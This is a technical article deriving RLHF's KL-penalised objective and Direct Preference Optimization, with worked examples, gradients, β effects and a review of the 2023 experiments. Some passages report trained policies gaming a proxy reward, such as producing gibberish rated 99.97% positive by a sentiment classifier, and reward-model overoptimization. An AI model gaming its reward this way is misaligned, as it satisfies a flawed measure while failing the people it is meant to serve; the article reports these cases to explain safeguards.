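# Direct Preference Optimization, its log-ratio reward, and negative preference optimization

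## Preference training and the KL penalty before DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's preferences between answers. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one of which somebody judged better, and DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used to make its models follow instructions. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which followed in 2024, keeps only the part of DPO that deals with the worse answer and uses it to make a model forget chosen parts of its training data.

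DPO and negative preference optimization are both based on the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a frozen earlier copy. This ratio comes from the mathematics of RLHF.

### Language models as policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

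π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treated a language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. This is why the model is written as π, the usual symbol for a policy.

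Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log probability of a response, log π(y|x), is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.09 and log probability −2.41 (with natural logs, as everywhere below). Every token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have lower log probabilities than short ones.

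Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the negative log probability of a vast amount of text. Korbak (2024) explains in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that text from the internet contains plenty that nobody wants an assistant to imitate, such as falsehoods and insults. The first remedy, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the same loss but trains the model on demonstrations of good answers written by people. But as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the loss still does not distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a harmless one, such as the wrong choice between two synonyms.

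### From preferences to a reward

People can tell a model which errors matter by judging its output. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that labellers could not give consistent fine-grained scores, but comparing responses is easier. The usual unit of data is therefore a preference pair, which contains a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w and l stand for "win" and "lose").

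To get from comparisons to a numerical score, RLHF borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of people preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a probability of 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has a probability of 0.88. Because the probability depends only on the difference in rewards, adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change it, and developers have to set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted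 their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

The reward model is a second neural network, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its loss on one pair is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the choice the labeller made:

loss = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

The loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two responses equally, 0.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the rejected response 2 points higher. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

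By March 2022 the whole pipeline had settled into the form that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). About 40 contractors supplied the human judgment.

1. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so this is a cheap way to collect comparisons. The team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on them.
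3. The team then trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model, using 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all.

Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and at equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The reward model used in training was far from perfect, though. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

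### The objective and its penalty

Reinforcement learning against a reward model has an obvious goal, which is to make the average reward as high as possible. The RLHF objective subtracts something from it:

maximise (average of r(x,y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π || π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

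KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric because it averages over responses that the policy produces. The penalty is therefore large when the policy often produces text to which the reference assigns very low probability, and much smaller when the policy stops producing some of the reference's responses. The coefficient β sets the weight of the divergence relative to the reward.

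The expression inside the sum is a log ratio, and the divergence is its average over the policy's own responses, so the penalty is easy to apply. For each sampled response, the training program computes the two log probabilities, subtracts β times their difference from the reward, and passes the result to the learning algorithm. Since log probabilities are sums over tokens, the program can apply the penalty token by token, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

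The reinforcement learning algorithm was nearly always proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples responses from the policy, scores them, and updates the policy in small steps to make responses that scored better than expected more likely. Ordinary backpropagation from the score to the policy doesn't work because sampling a token is a discrete choice, which gradients can't pass through.

### What the penalty is for

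One purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. A reward model is trained on only a narrow range of text, and its scores for anything outside that range may be meaningless. Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for continuing stories in a way that a sentiment classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, would rate as positive. Without the penalty, the model answered every prompt with strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated as 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness produced different gibberish with the same score, which showed that encouraging randomness was not enough and that the policy also had to stay near natural language.

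Less extreme drift also does damage. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarising policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. They treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward and used it to label comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy reward models. As a policy trained against a proxy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

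Gao and colleagues found less support for the penalty itself, since policies trained with and without it had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence. The penalty made the gold reward settle sooner, much as stopping the training early would have done. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings, and they tested it in only one artificial set-up. Still, it suggests that keeping the policy close to the reference protects it, however one enforces that limit.

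How far the policy can safely move from the reference model depends on the amount of comparison data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a rule in which the achievable gain in true reward grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more divergence brings no further gain and risks harm. Doubling the useful K therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. This fit is stronger support for the rule than the derivation, which drastically simplifies the problem by treating the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal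 distribution.

The penalty also preserves variety, which would be a reason to keep it even if the reward model were flawless. Without the penalty, if one response has the highest reward, the policy with the highest average reward gives that response every time, because any probability placed on other responses lowers the average. A model asked for a short poem about rain would always return the same poem. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse and trace it to the objective itself, so better exploration or a better reward doesn't remove it.

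The penalty can't correct bad judgment in the labels. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarising experiments, which used the penalty, the policy trained on 60,000 labels learned to copy whole sentences from news articles 98% of the time. The labellers liked this, probably because checking for copied sentences is a quick way to check accuracy.

### The best possible policy

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and both DPO and NPO depend on it. Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation in full, but the result is older, and Ziegler and colleagues were already using it in 2019. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The quantity to maximise is

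Σ_y π(y) · [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

Σ_y π(y) · [ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β ]

Now r(y)/β is the same as log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the other logarithm:

Σ_y π(y) · log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, so they aren't probabilities. Call their sum Z, and divide each of them by it:

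Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With π* in place, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π || π*) − log Z. Nothing in Z depends on the policy π, so the second term is a constant. The first term is never negative, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. With the prompt back in the notation, the optimum is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Under the best policy, the probability of each response is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward and divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. Z(x) is called the partition function. The derivation allows π to be any distribution, but a real network may only get close to the optimum.

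A small example shows the formula at work. Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the response people would like best is the one the reference produces least often. Take β = 1. The factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, and multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. These add up to Z = 2.793. Dividing by Z gives optimal probabilities of about 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The same calculation for other values of β gives this:

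| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 5 | 0.429 | 0.315 | 0.256 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference to increase reward. At β = 0.1, response C would get about 99.99% of the probability, so the distribution would nearly collapse onto one response.

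At β = 1, the optimum scores 1.03, a reward of 1.35 minus a penalty of 0.32. This is higher than the score of either alternative. A policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, for a total of 0.39. Leaving the reference unchanged scores 0.70, with no penalty.

At β = 1, the probability of response B falls from 0.300 to 0.292, even though its reward of 1 is above the reference model's average of 0.7. A response's probability rises only if its factor exp(r/β) is larger than Z, the average of those factors under the reference model. At β = 1, C's large factor raises Z above B's factor. At β = 5, the factors are closer together and B's factor is larger than Z, so its probability rises.

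Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so β values from different projects can be compared only if their rewards are on the same scale.

### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs given evidence, in which the reference model is the prior, the distribution over responses before preferences are taken into account. The factor exp(r(x,y)/β) is the evidence, the optimal policy is the posterior, and Z(x) is the normalising constant.

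Rewards must not exceed zero if the factor is to be a probability, as Bayes' rule requires here. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example meets this condition and leaves the optimum unchanged. With β = 1, the factors become 0.135, 0.368 and 1, which can be read as the probabilities that A, B and C are acceptable. If the prior is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the response is found acceptable, Bayes' rule gives (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), the same answer as before. Halving β squares each factor, as if a second, independent judge had also found the response acceptable.

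The reading explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. As the derivation showed, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from a target distribution, and a target distribution includes a variety of outputs. Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning. They observe that maximising reward without the divergence term makes models degenerate, while other methods that minimise a divergence work well without reinforcement learning. They concede that the reading gives little help in choosing settings such as β and doesn't explain why reward tends to grow in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

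In the Bayesian reading, the reference model is the prior, and a prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. The optimal policy can therefore only reweight responses that the reference model could already produce.

### Why the formula was not enough

Researchers used PPO despite having an exact formula for the best policy because Z(x) is impractical to compute. The sum is easy with three responses, but for real text it runs over every possible response. GPT-2, the model in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their story continuations were 24 tokens long. A single prompt therefore has more than 10¹¹² possible continuations, and the reward model would have to score each one. An answer of several hundred tokens has far more possibilities, and Z(x) has to be computed separately for every prompt.

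When β is large, Z(x) can be estimated by sampling. Because it is an average over the reference model's responses, one can draw many responses from the reference and average their factors. Ziegler and colleagues did this for their sentiment task to see how close PPO had come to the optimum. When β is small, a few very rare, very high-scoring responses supply most of the average, and a sample of ordinary size will miss them. Ziegler and colleagues could not draw enough samples at the larger divergences that their PPO policies reached. Gao and colleagues give a related figure. Moving about 10 nats from the reference (the nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logs) by drawing many responses and keeping the best takes 60,000 draws per prompt.

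RLHF therefore approached the optimum by trial and error, which took a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues used four networks of the same size during training: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model, and a value network that predicts the expected score. Reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. The results were also hard to control. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a chosen KL divergence. DPO starts from the same formula for π*, but its loss needs neither Z(x) nor a separate reward model.

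## How DPO turns the log ratio into a reward

The closed-form optimum gives the best policy for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues, who released DPO in May 2023, inverted the formula to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best. Substituting this expression into the reward model's loss makes the loss depend on the policy, so fitting the preferences trains the policy itself.

### Inverting the optimum

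Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula for the best policy, π*, gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

So the reward of a response is β times its log ratio, plus β log Z, which is the same for every response to that prompt. In the example with three responses, rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1, Z was 2.793, so each reward equals the response's log ratio plus 1.027, which is log Z.

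| Response | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log ratio | Log ratio + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 | 0 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.292 | −0.027 | 1 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.973 | 2 |

The formula still contains Z(x), which is as impractical to compute as before. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is part of both, so it cancels:

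r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log [π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]

In the example, the log ratios of C and A differ by 0.973 + 1.027 = 2, as do their rewards. The probability that people prefer C to A is σ(2) = 0.88, which we can calculate without Z.

### The loss

Now replace π* with π_θ, the model in training, where θ stands for its parameters. Its implicit reward for a response is

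r̂_θ(x,y) = β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Putting this into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The example shows why this loss leads to the right policy. If many people compare the three responses and follow the Bradley–Terry model, 73% prefer B to A, 73% prefer C to B and 88% prefer C to A. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts these same percentages, which requires B's log ratio to be 1 higher than A's and C's to be 2 higher than A's. If A's log ratio is a, the three probabilities are 0.5·exp(a), 0.3·exp(a+1) and 0.2·exp(a+2), which add up to 2.793·exp(a). Since probabilities must add up to one, a = −log 2.793 = −1.027, and the policy is the optimum in the table. This doesn't require computing Z, because a language model's probabilities add up to one by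 construction.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, rearranges the difference inside the sigmoid as a change in odds:

β · ( log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_l|x)] − log [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

In the example, the reference model gives A 2.5 times the probability of C, while the optimal policy gives C 2.96 times the probability of A. The odds have shifted by a factor of exp(2), or 7.39. DPO fits this shift, not the final odds. The implicit reward can therefore rank two responses correctly while the trained model still gives the worse one a higher probability. With β = 5, the optimal policy in the example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.429, 0.315 and 0.256, so A is still the most likely response even though C has the highest implicit reward.

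The same substitution works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of each choice is exp(r) for the chosen response divided by the sum of exp(r) over the responses still available. After the substitution, every r contains the same β log Z(x) term, which cancels from each fraction. Rafailov and colleagues use this to derive a DPO loss for whole rankings.

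### Which reward the log ratio picks out

Dropping β log Z(x) looks like a loss of information. A freely trained reward model can output any number for any response, whereas an implicit reward has to come from a probability distribution. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this restriction costs nothing, and their proof begins by sorting rewards into classes. Two reward functions r and r′ are equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt:

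r(x,y) − r′(x,y) = f(x) for some function f

Rewards of (0, 1, 2) for A, B and C are equivalent to (−2, −1, 0) and to (10, 11, 12). They aren't equivalent to (0, 2, 4), which would imply stronger preferences.

Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities (Lemma 1). This holds for Bradley–Terry because its probabilities depend only on differences in reward, and it also holds for Plackett–Luce. So no amount of preference data can distinguish two equivalent rewards.

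Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy (Lemma 2). Adding f(x) to the reward for every response multiplies both π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels. The optimal policy therefore doesn't depend on f(x), the part of the reward that preference data can't determine.

Theorem 1 states that if β is positive and the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, then every class contains a reward of the form β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for some policy π. To prove this, we can subtract β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class. By the inverted formula, the result equals β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and it is still in the class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt.

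Each class contains only one log-ratio reward. If the log-ratio rewards of two policies π and π′ differed only by a function f(x) of the prompt, then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. Each policy's probabilities sum to one over all responses, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be 0.

The log ratio therefore picks out the one member of each class for which Z(x) = 1:

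Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1

For the example, this sum is 0.5 · 0.358 + 0.3 · 0.973 + 0.2 · 2.645, which equals 1. Rewards of (0, 1, 2), (−2, −1, 0) and (10, 11, 12) all become (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973). This also gives zero a meaning it lacks in an ordinary reward model. An implicit reward of zero means the response is exactly as probable as under the reference model, and a negative one means training has made it less probable.

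The theorem holds if the policy can be any distribution, which is only approximately true of a real network. It establishes which rewards a policy can represent, but it doesn't guarantee that training on a limited set of pairs will find the right one, and DPO and RLHF can reach different results there. The assumption about the reference model is easier to meet, since language models give every token a probability above zero, though Zhao points out that the probability of a whole response can still be extremely small.

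### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss shows how DPO changes the model. Write u for the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's, so that the loss is −log σ(u). Its derivative with respect to u is −(1 − σ(u)), which is the same as −σ(−u). The reference model is frozen, so its log probabilities disappear when one differentiates u with respect to the parameters:

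∇u = β [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

∇loss = −β · σ( r̂_θ(x,y_l) − r̂_θ(x,y_w) ) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The bracketed term raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the model orders the pair. It is 0.12 when the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.88 when the rejected response's is higher by 2. Before the first update, the policy and the reference are the same model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 1/2.

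(Anyone checking this against the original paper should use the gradient in its main text. The derivation in the appendix swaps the chosen and rejected responses, which reverses the weight. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, derives it step by step with the right signs.)

Suppose the only label in the example is that C beats A, and the model has one adjustable score per response, which a softmax turns into probabilities. With β = 1 and a step size of 1, the first update raises C's score by 0.5 and lowers A's by 0.5. The probabilities of A, B and C go from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.325, 0.322, 0.353). The difference in implicit reward is now 1, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31. The weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27, so the next update is about half as large. B has gained a little probability, even though it wasn't part of the comparison, because the three probabilities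 have to add up to one.

When labels conflict, the weights determine where training settles. If 88% of people prefer C to A and 12% prefer A to C, the majority's labels push the difference up and the minority's push it down. At a difference of 2, each majority label has a weight of 0.12 and each minority label a weight of 0.88. The total upward push is 0.88 × 0.12 and the total downward push is 0.12 × 0.88, so they cancel.

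### Training without the weight

The reference model enters the gradient only through the weight. Without the weight, training would raise the log probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones, with nothing to keep the model close to the reference. This is close to unlikelihood training, an older method that Rafailov and colleagues used as a baseline.

When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the unlikelihood model produced a few relevant words and then repeated "when" for the rest of the output. Rafailov and colleagues left it out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were mostly meaningless. They attribute this to minimising likelihood without a constraint. A log probability has no lower limit, so a model can keep reducing the loss by making a rejected response less likely, long after it has stopped producing that response. Each such update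 also changes parameters that the model needs for ordinary text. In DPO, the weight of a pair shrinks towards zero as the gap in implicit reward grows, so the pair gradually stops affecting the model.

This baseline is only rough evidence for the weight itself, because it also removes the reference model. The two are hard to separate, since the weight is a function of the log ratios.

### Two effects of β

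In both the RLHF objective and DPO, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For the implicit rewards of two responses to differ by 2, their log ratios must differ by 2/β. That is 0.4 when β is 5, and 20 when β is 0.1, the default value used by Rafailov and colleagues. A difference of 20 multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 485 million, but the change is spread over many tokens. If both responses are 100 tokens long, raising each token's log probability by 0.1 in one response and lowering it by 0.1 in the other is enough.

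A smaller β therefore lets the policy end up further from the reference. But β also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller β makes each update weaker. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reverses the usual account of β, saying that larger values enforce stronger updates and smaller values keep the model closer to the reference. This is correct for the size of the first updates but not for the optimum.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) measured both effects on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. At the start of training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the difference in log ratios is exactly −β/2. The measured gradients were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. At a fixed learning rate, the final KL divergence from the reference rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but was much lower at even smaller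 values of β, where the model hardly moved.

Kruzhilov explains the peak by assuming that training effectively stops once the derivative falls below some small tolerance τ. Let Δ be the difference between the two log ratios. Setting β·σ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives the point where the model comes to rest:

Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the derivative is under the tolerance before the first step, so training doesn't change the model. Above 2τ, Δ rises with β to a maximum at β ≈ 4.6τ, then falls as β increases further, as the usual account of β predicts. These runs used plain gradient descent. Developers normally train language models with adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradients and hide most of the effect until β is very small. For ordinary settings, it is therefore still reasonable to think of β as how strongly the model is tied to the reference.

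Comparing runs by their loss can be misleading because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. A run with β = 0.1 and Δ = 10 has the same loss as a run with β = 0.01 and Δ = 100, although the second model has moved much further. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold.

How small β should be has to be found by experiment. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 64,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, and corrected the scores for answer length. For the Mistral model, they also counted how often the better response in a held-out pair had the higher implicit reward and how often it had the higher probability.

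| β | Mistral score | Better response has higher implicit reward | Better response has higher probability | Tülu 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 50.0% | 43.5% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% | degenerate output |

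Both models did best with a β well below the customary 0.1, and both got worse when β was lowered slightly further. The table also shows the gap between reward and probability in real models. At β = 0.1, the Mistral model's implicit reward picked the better response 72% of the time, but its probabilities did no better than chance. A smaller β closes much of this gap because it lets the policy move far enough from the reference model to reverse its ordering. It also allows more extreme changes to the probabilities of individual tokens, which Liu and colleagues think is why the models eventually got worse.

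### Choosing the reference model

As in RLHF, the reference is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. Ideally, this is also the model that generated the responses in the preference data. But developers often use public datasets and may not have access to that model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses alone, then use it as both the reference and the starting point for DPO. This brings the reference closer to the distribution the data came from.

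Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, uses a copy of the model from before DPO training as the reference, unless the user supplies another. Liu and colleagues tried two more capable models as references and found that a stronger reference helped only if it was compatible with the model in training. Compatibility probably depends on similar architecture or pretraining data. The reference and the model in training did not need to share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

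### What one training step computes

A DPO training step is close to an ordinary supervised one. The program takes a batch of preference pairs (64 in the original experiments) and does the following:

1. It runs the policy on each prompt followed by the chosen response, and again with the rejected response, and adds up the log probabilities of the response tokens.
2. It does the same with the reference model, without tracking gradients.
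3. It subtracts to get the two log ratios, takes their difference, multiplies by β and computes −log σ of the result.
4. It averages this over the batch and updates the policy by backpropagation.

The loss for each pair depends on four log probabilities. Suppose the policy assigns the chosen response a log probability of −120 and the rejected one −95, while the reference assigns them −124 and −93. The log ratios are 4 and −2, and their difference is 6. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards differ by 0.6, so the loss is 0.44 and the weight is 0.35. The pair counts as correctly ordered because the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, even though the policy still assigns the rejected response a far higher probability. The "accuracy" that Hugging Face's software logs during training is the share of pairs ordered correctly in this sense.

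DPO trains the model without generating text and without a reward model or value network. It uses two networks, the model being trained and the reference model, while Stiennon and colleagues had to run four for PPO. The reference model's log probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once, store them, and train without running the reference model. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half.

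The price of this simplicity is that the data stay fixed. Unlike PPO, basic DPO learns only from responses that somebody collected in advance.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of at most 6 billion parameters. The first task was for GPT-2-large to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier serving as the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with the classifier, which gave six preference pairs per opening.

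Because the true reward was known, the experiment could test how well each method solved the penalised objective itself. It included 22 training runs with different settings, and reward and KL divergence were measured every 100 steps and plotted against each other. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, even when PPO was given the true reward instead of a learned reward model.

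This is the cleanest of the 2023 results because DPO and PPO have the same objective here, and no method could beat a perfect optimiser given the true reward. The gap must therefore come from PPO's difficulty finding the optimum, at least with the two implementations the team tried. The result doesn't show how the methods compare when the reward is people's judgment, or when PPO is tuned more carefully.

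The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using human preferences collected by Stiennon and colleagues. All the trained methods started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared their summaries with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untrained GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve results. The team barely tuned β, which they set to 0.5 for this task.

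Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as their main judge throughout, so they checked it against 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects. The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when also told to value concision. The researchers used the second wording for their main results because it produced verdicts closer to the human ones. In this comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, roughly two times in three.

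The human result favours DPO, but not by a wide margin. With 272 judgments, chance could shift the figure by about six points either way, and somewhat more because two raters judged each pair of summaries. A four-point lead from a judge whose preference reverses depending on the prompt is even weaker evidence.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the summarising models could handle unfamiliar text by giving them news articles. DPO's summaries beat the ones supplied with the articles 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25, compared with 26% and 23% for PPO. Both models did worse than on Reddit posts, but DPO still led, even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts. The researchers call this initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as PPO.

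The third task was dialogue, using an Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected final reply. The model was Pythia-2.8B, first fine-tuned on the preferred replies to obtain a reference. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the dataset's preferred ones, as judged by GPT-4. It did about as well as drawing 128 replies from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation for everyday use.

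This task had no proper comparison with PPO. The team tried a publicly available model that others had trained with PPO on the same data, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. They used the best-of-128 method as a rough substitute for PPO.

Some of the sample dialogues show the limits of the models and the judge, GPT-4. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model correctly answered nine but then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 instead chose the dataset's preferred reply, which was "11", and praised its accuracy.

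Later comparisons have been less favourable to DPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found that PPO was better when carefully tuned, and Ivison and colleagues, who found that DPO could match PPO given high-quality preference data. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, better data improved results by 8%, while using PPO instead of DPO improved them by 2.5%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists a comparison on the Anthropic dialogue data in which GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, with ties for the rest.

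Model size may also affect which method works best. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the ranking of training methods changed between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. A method's lead in models with 6 billion parameters or fewer is therefore weak evidence that it would lead in much larger ones.

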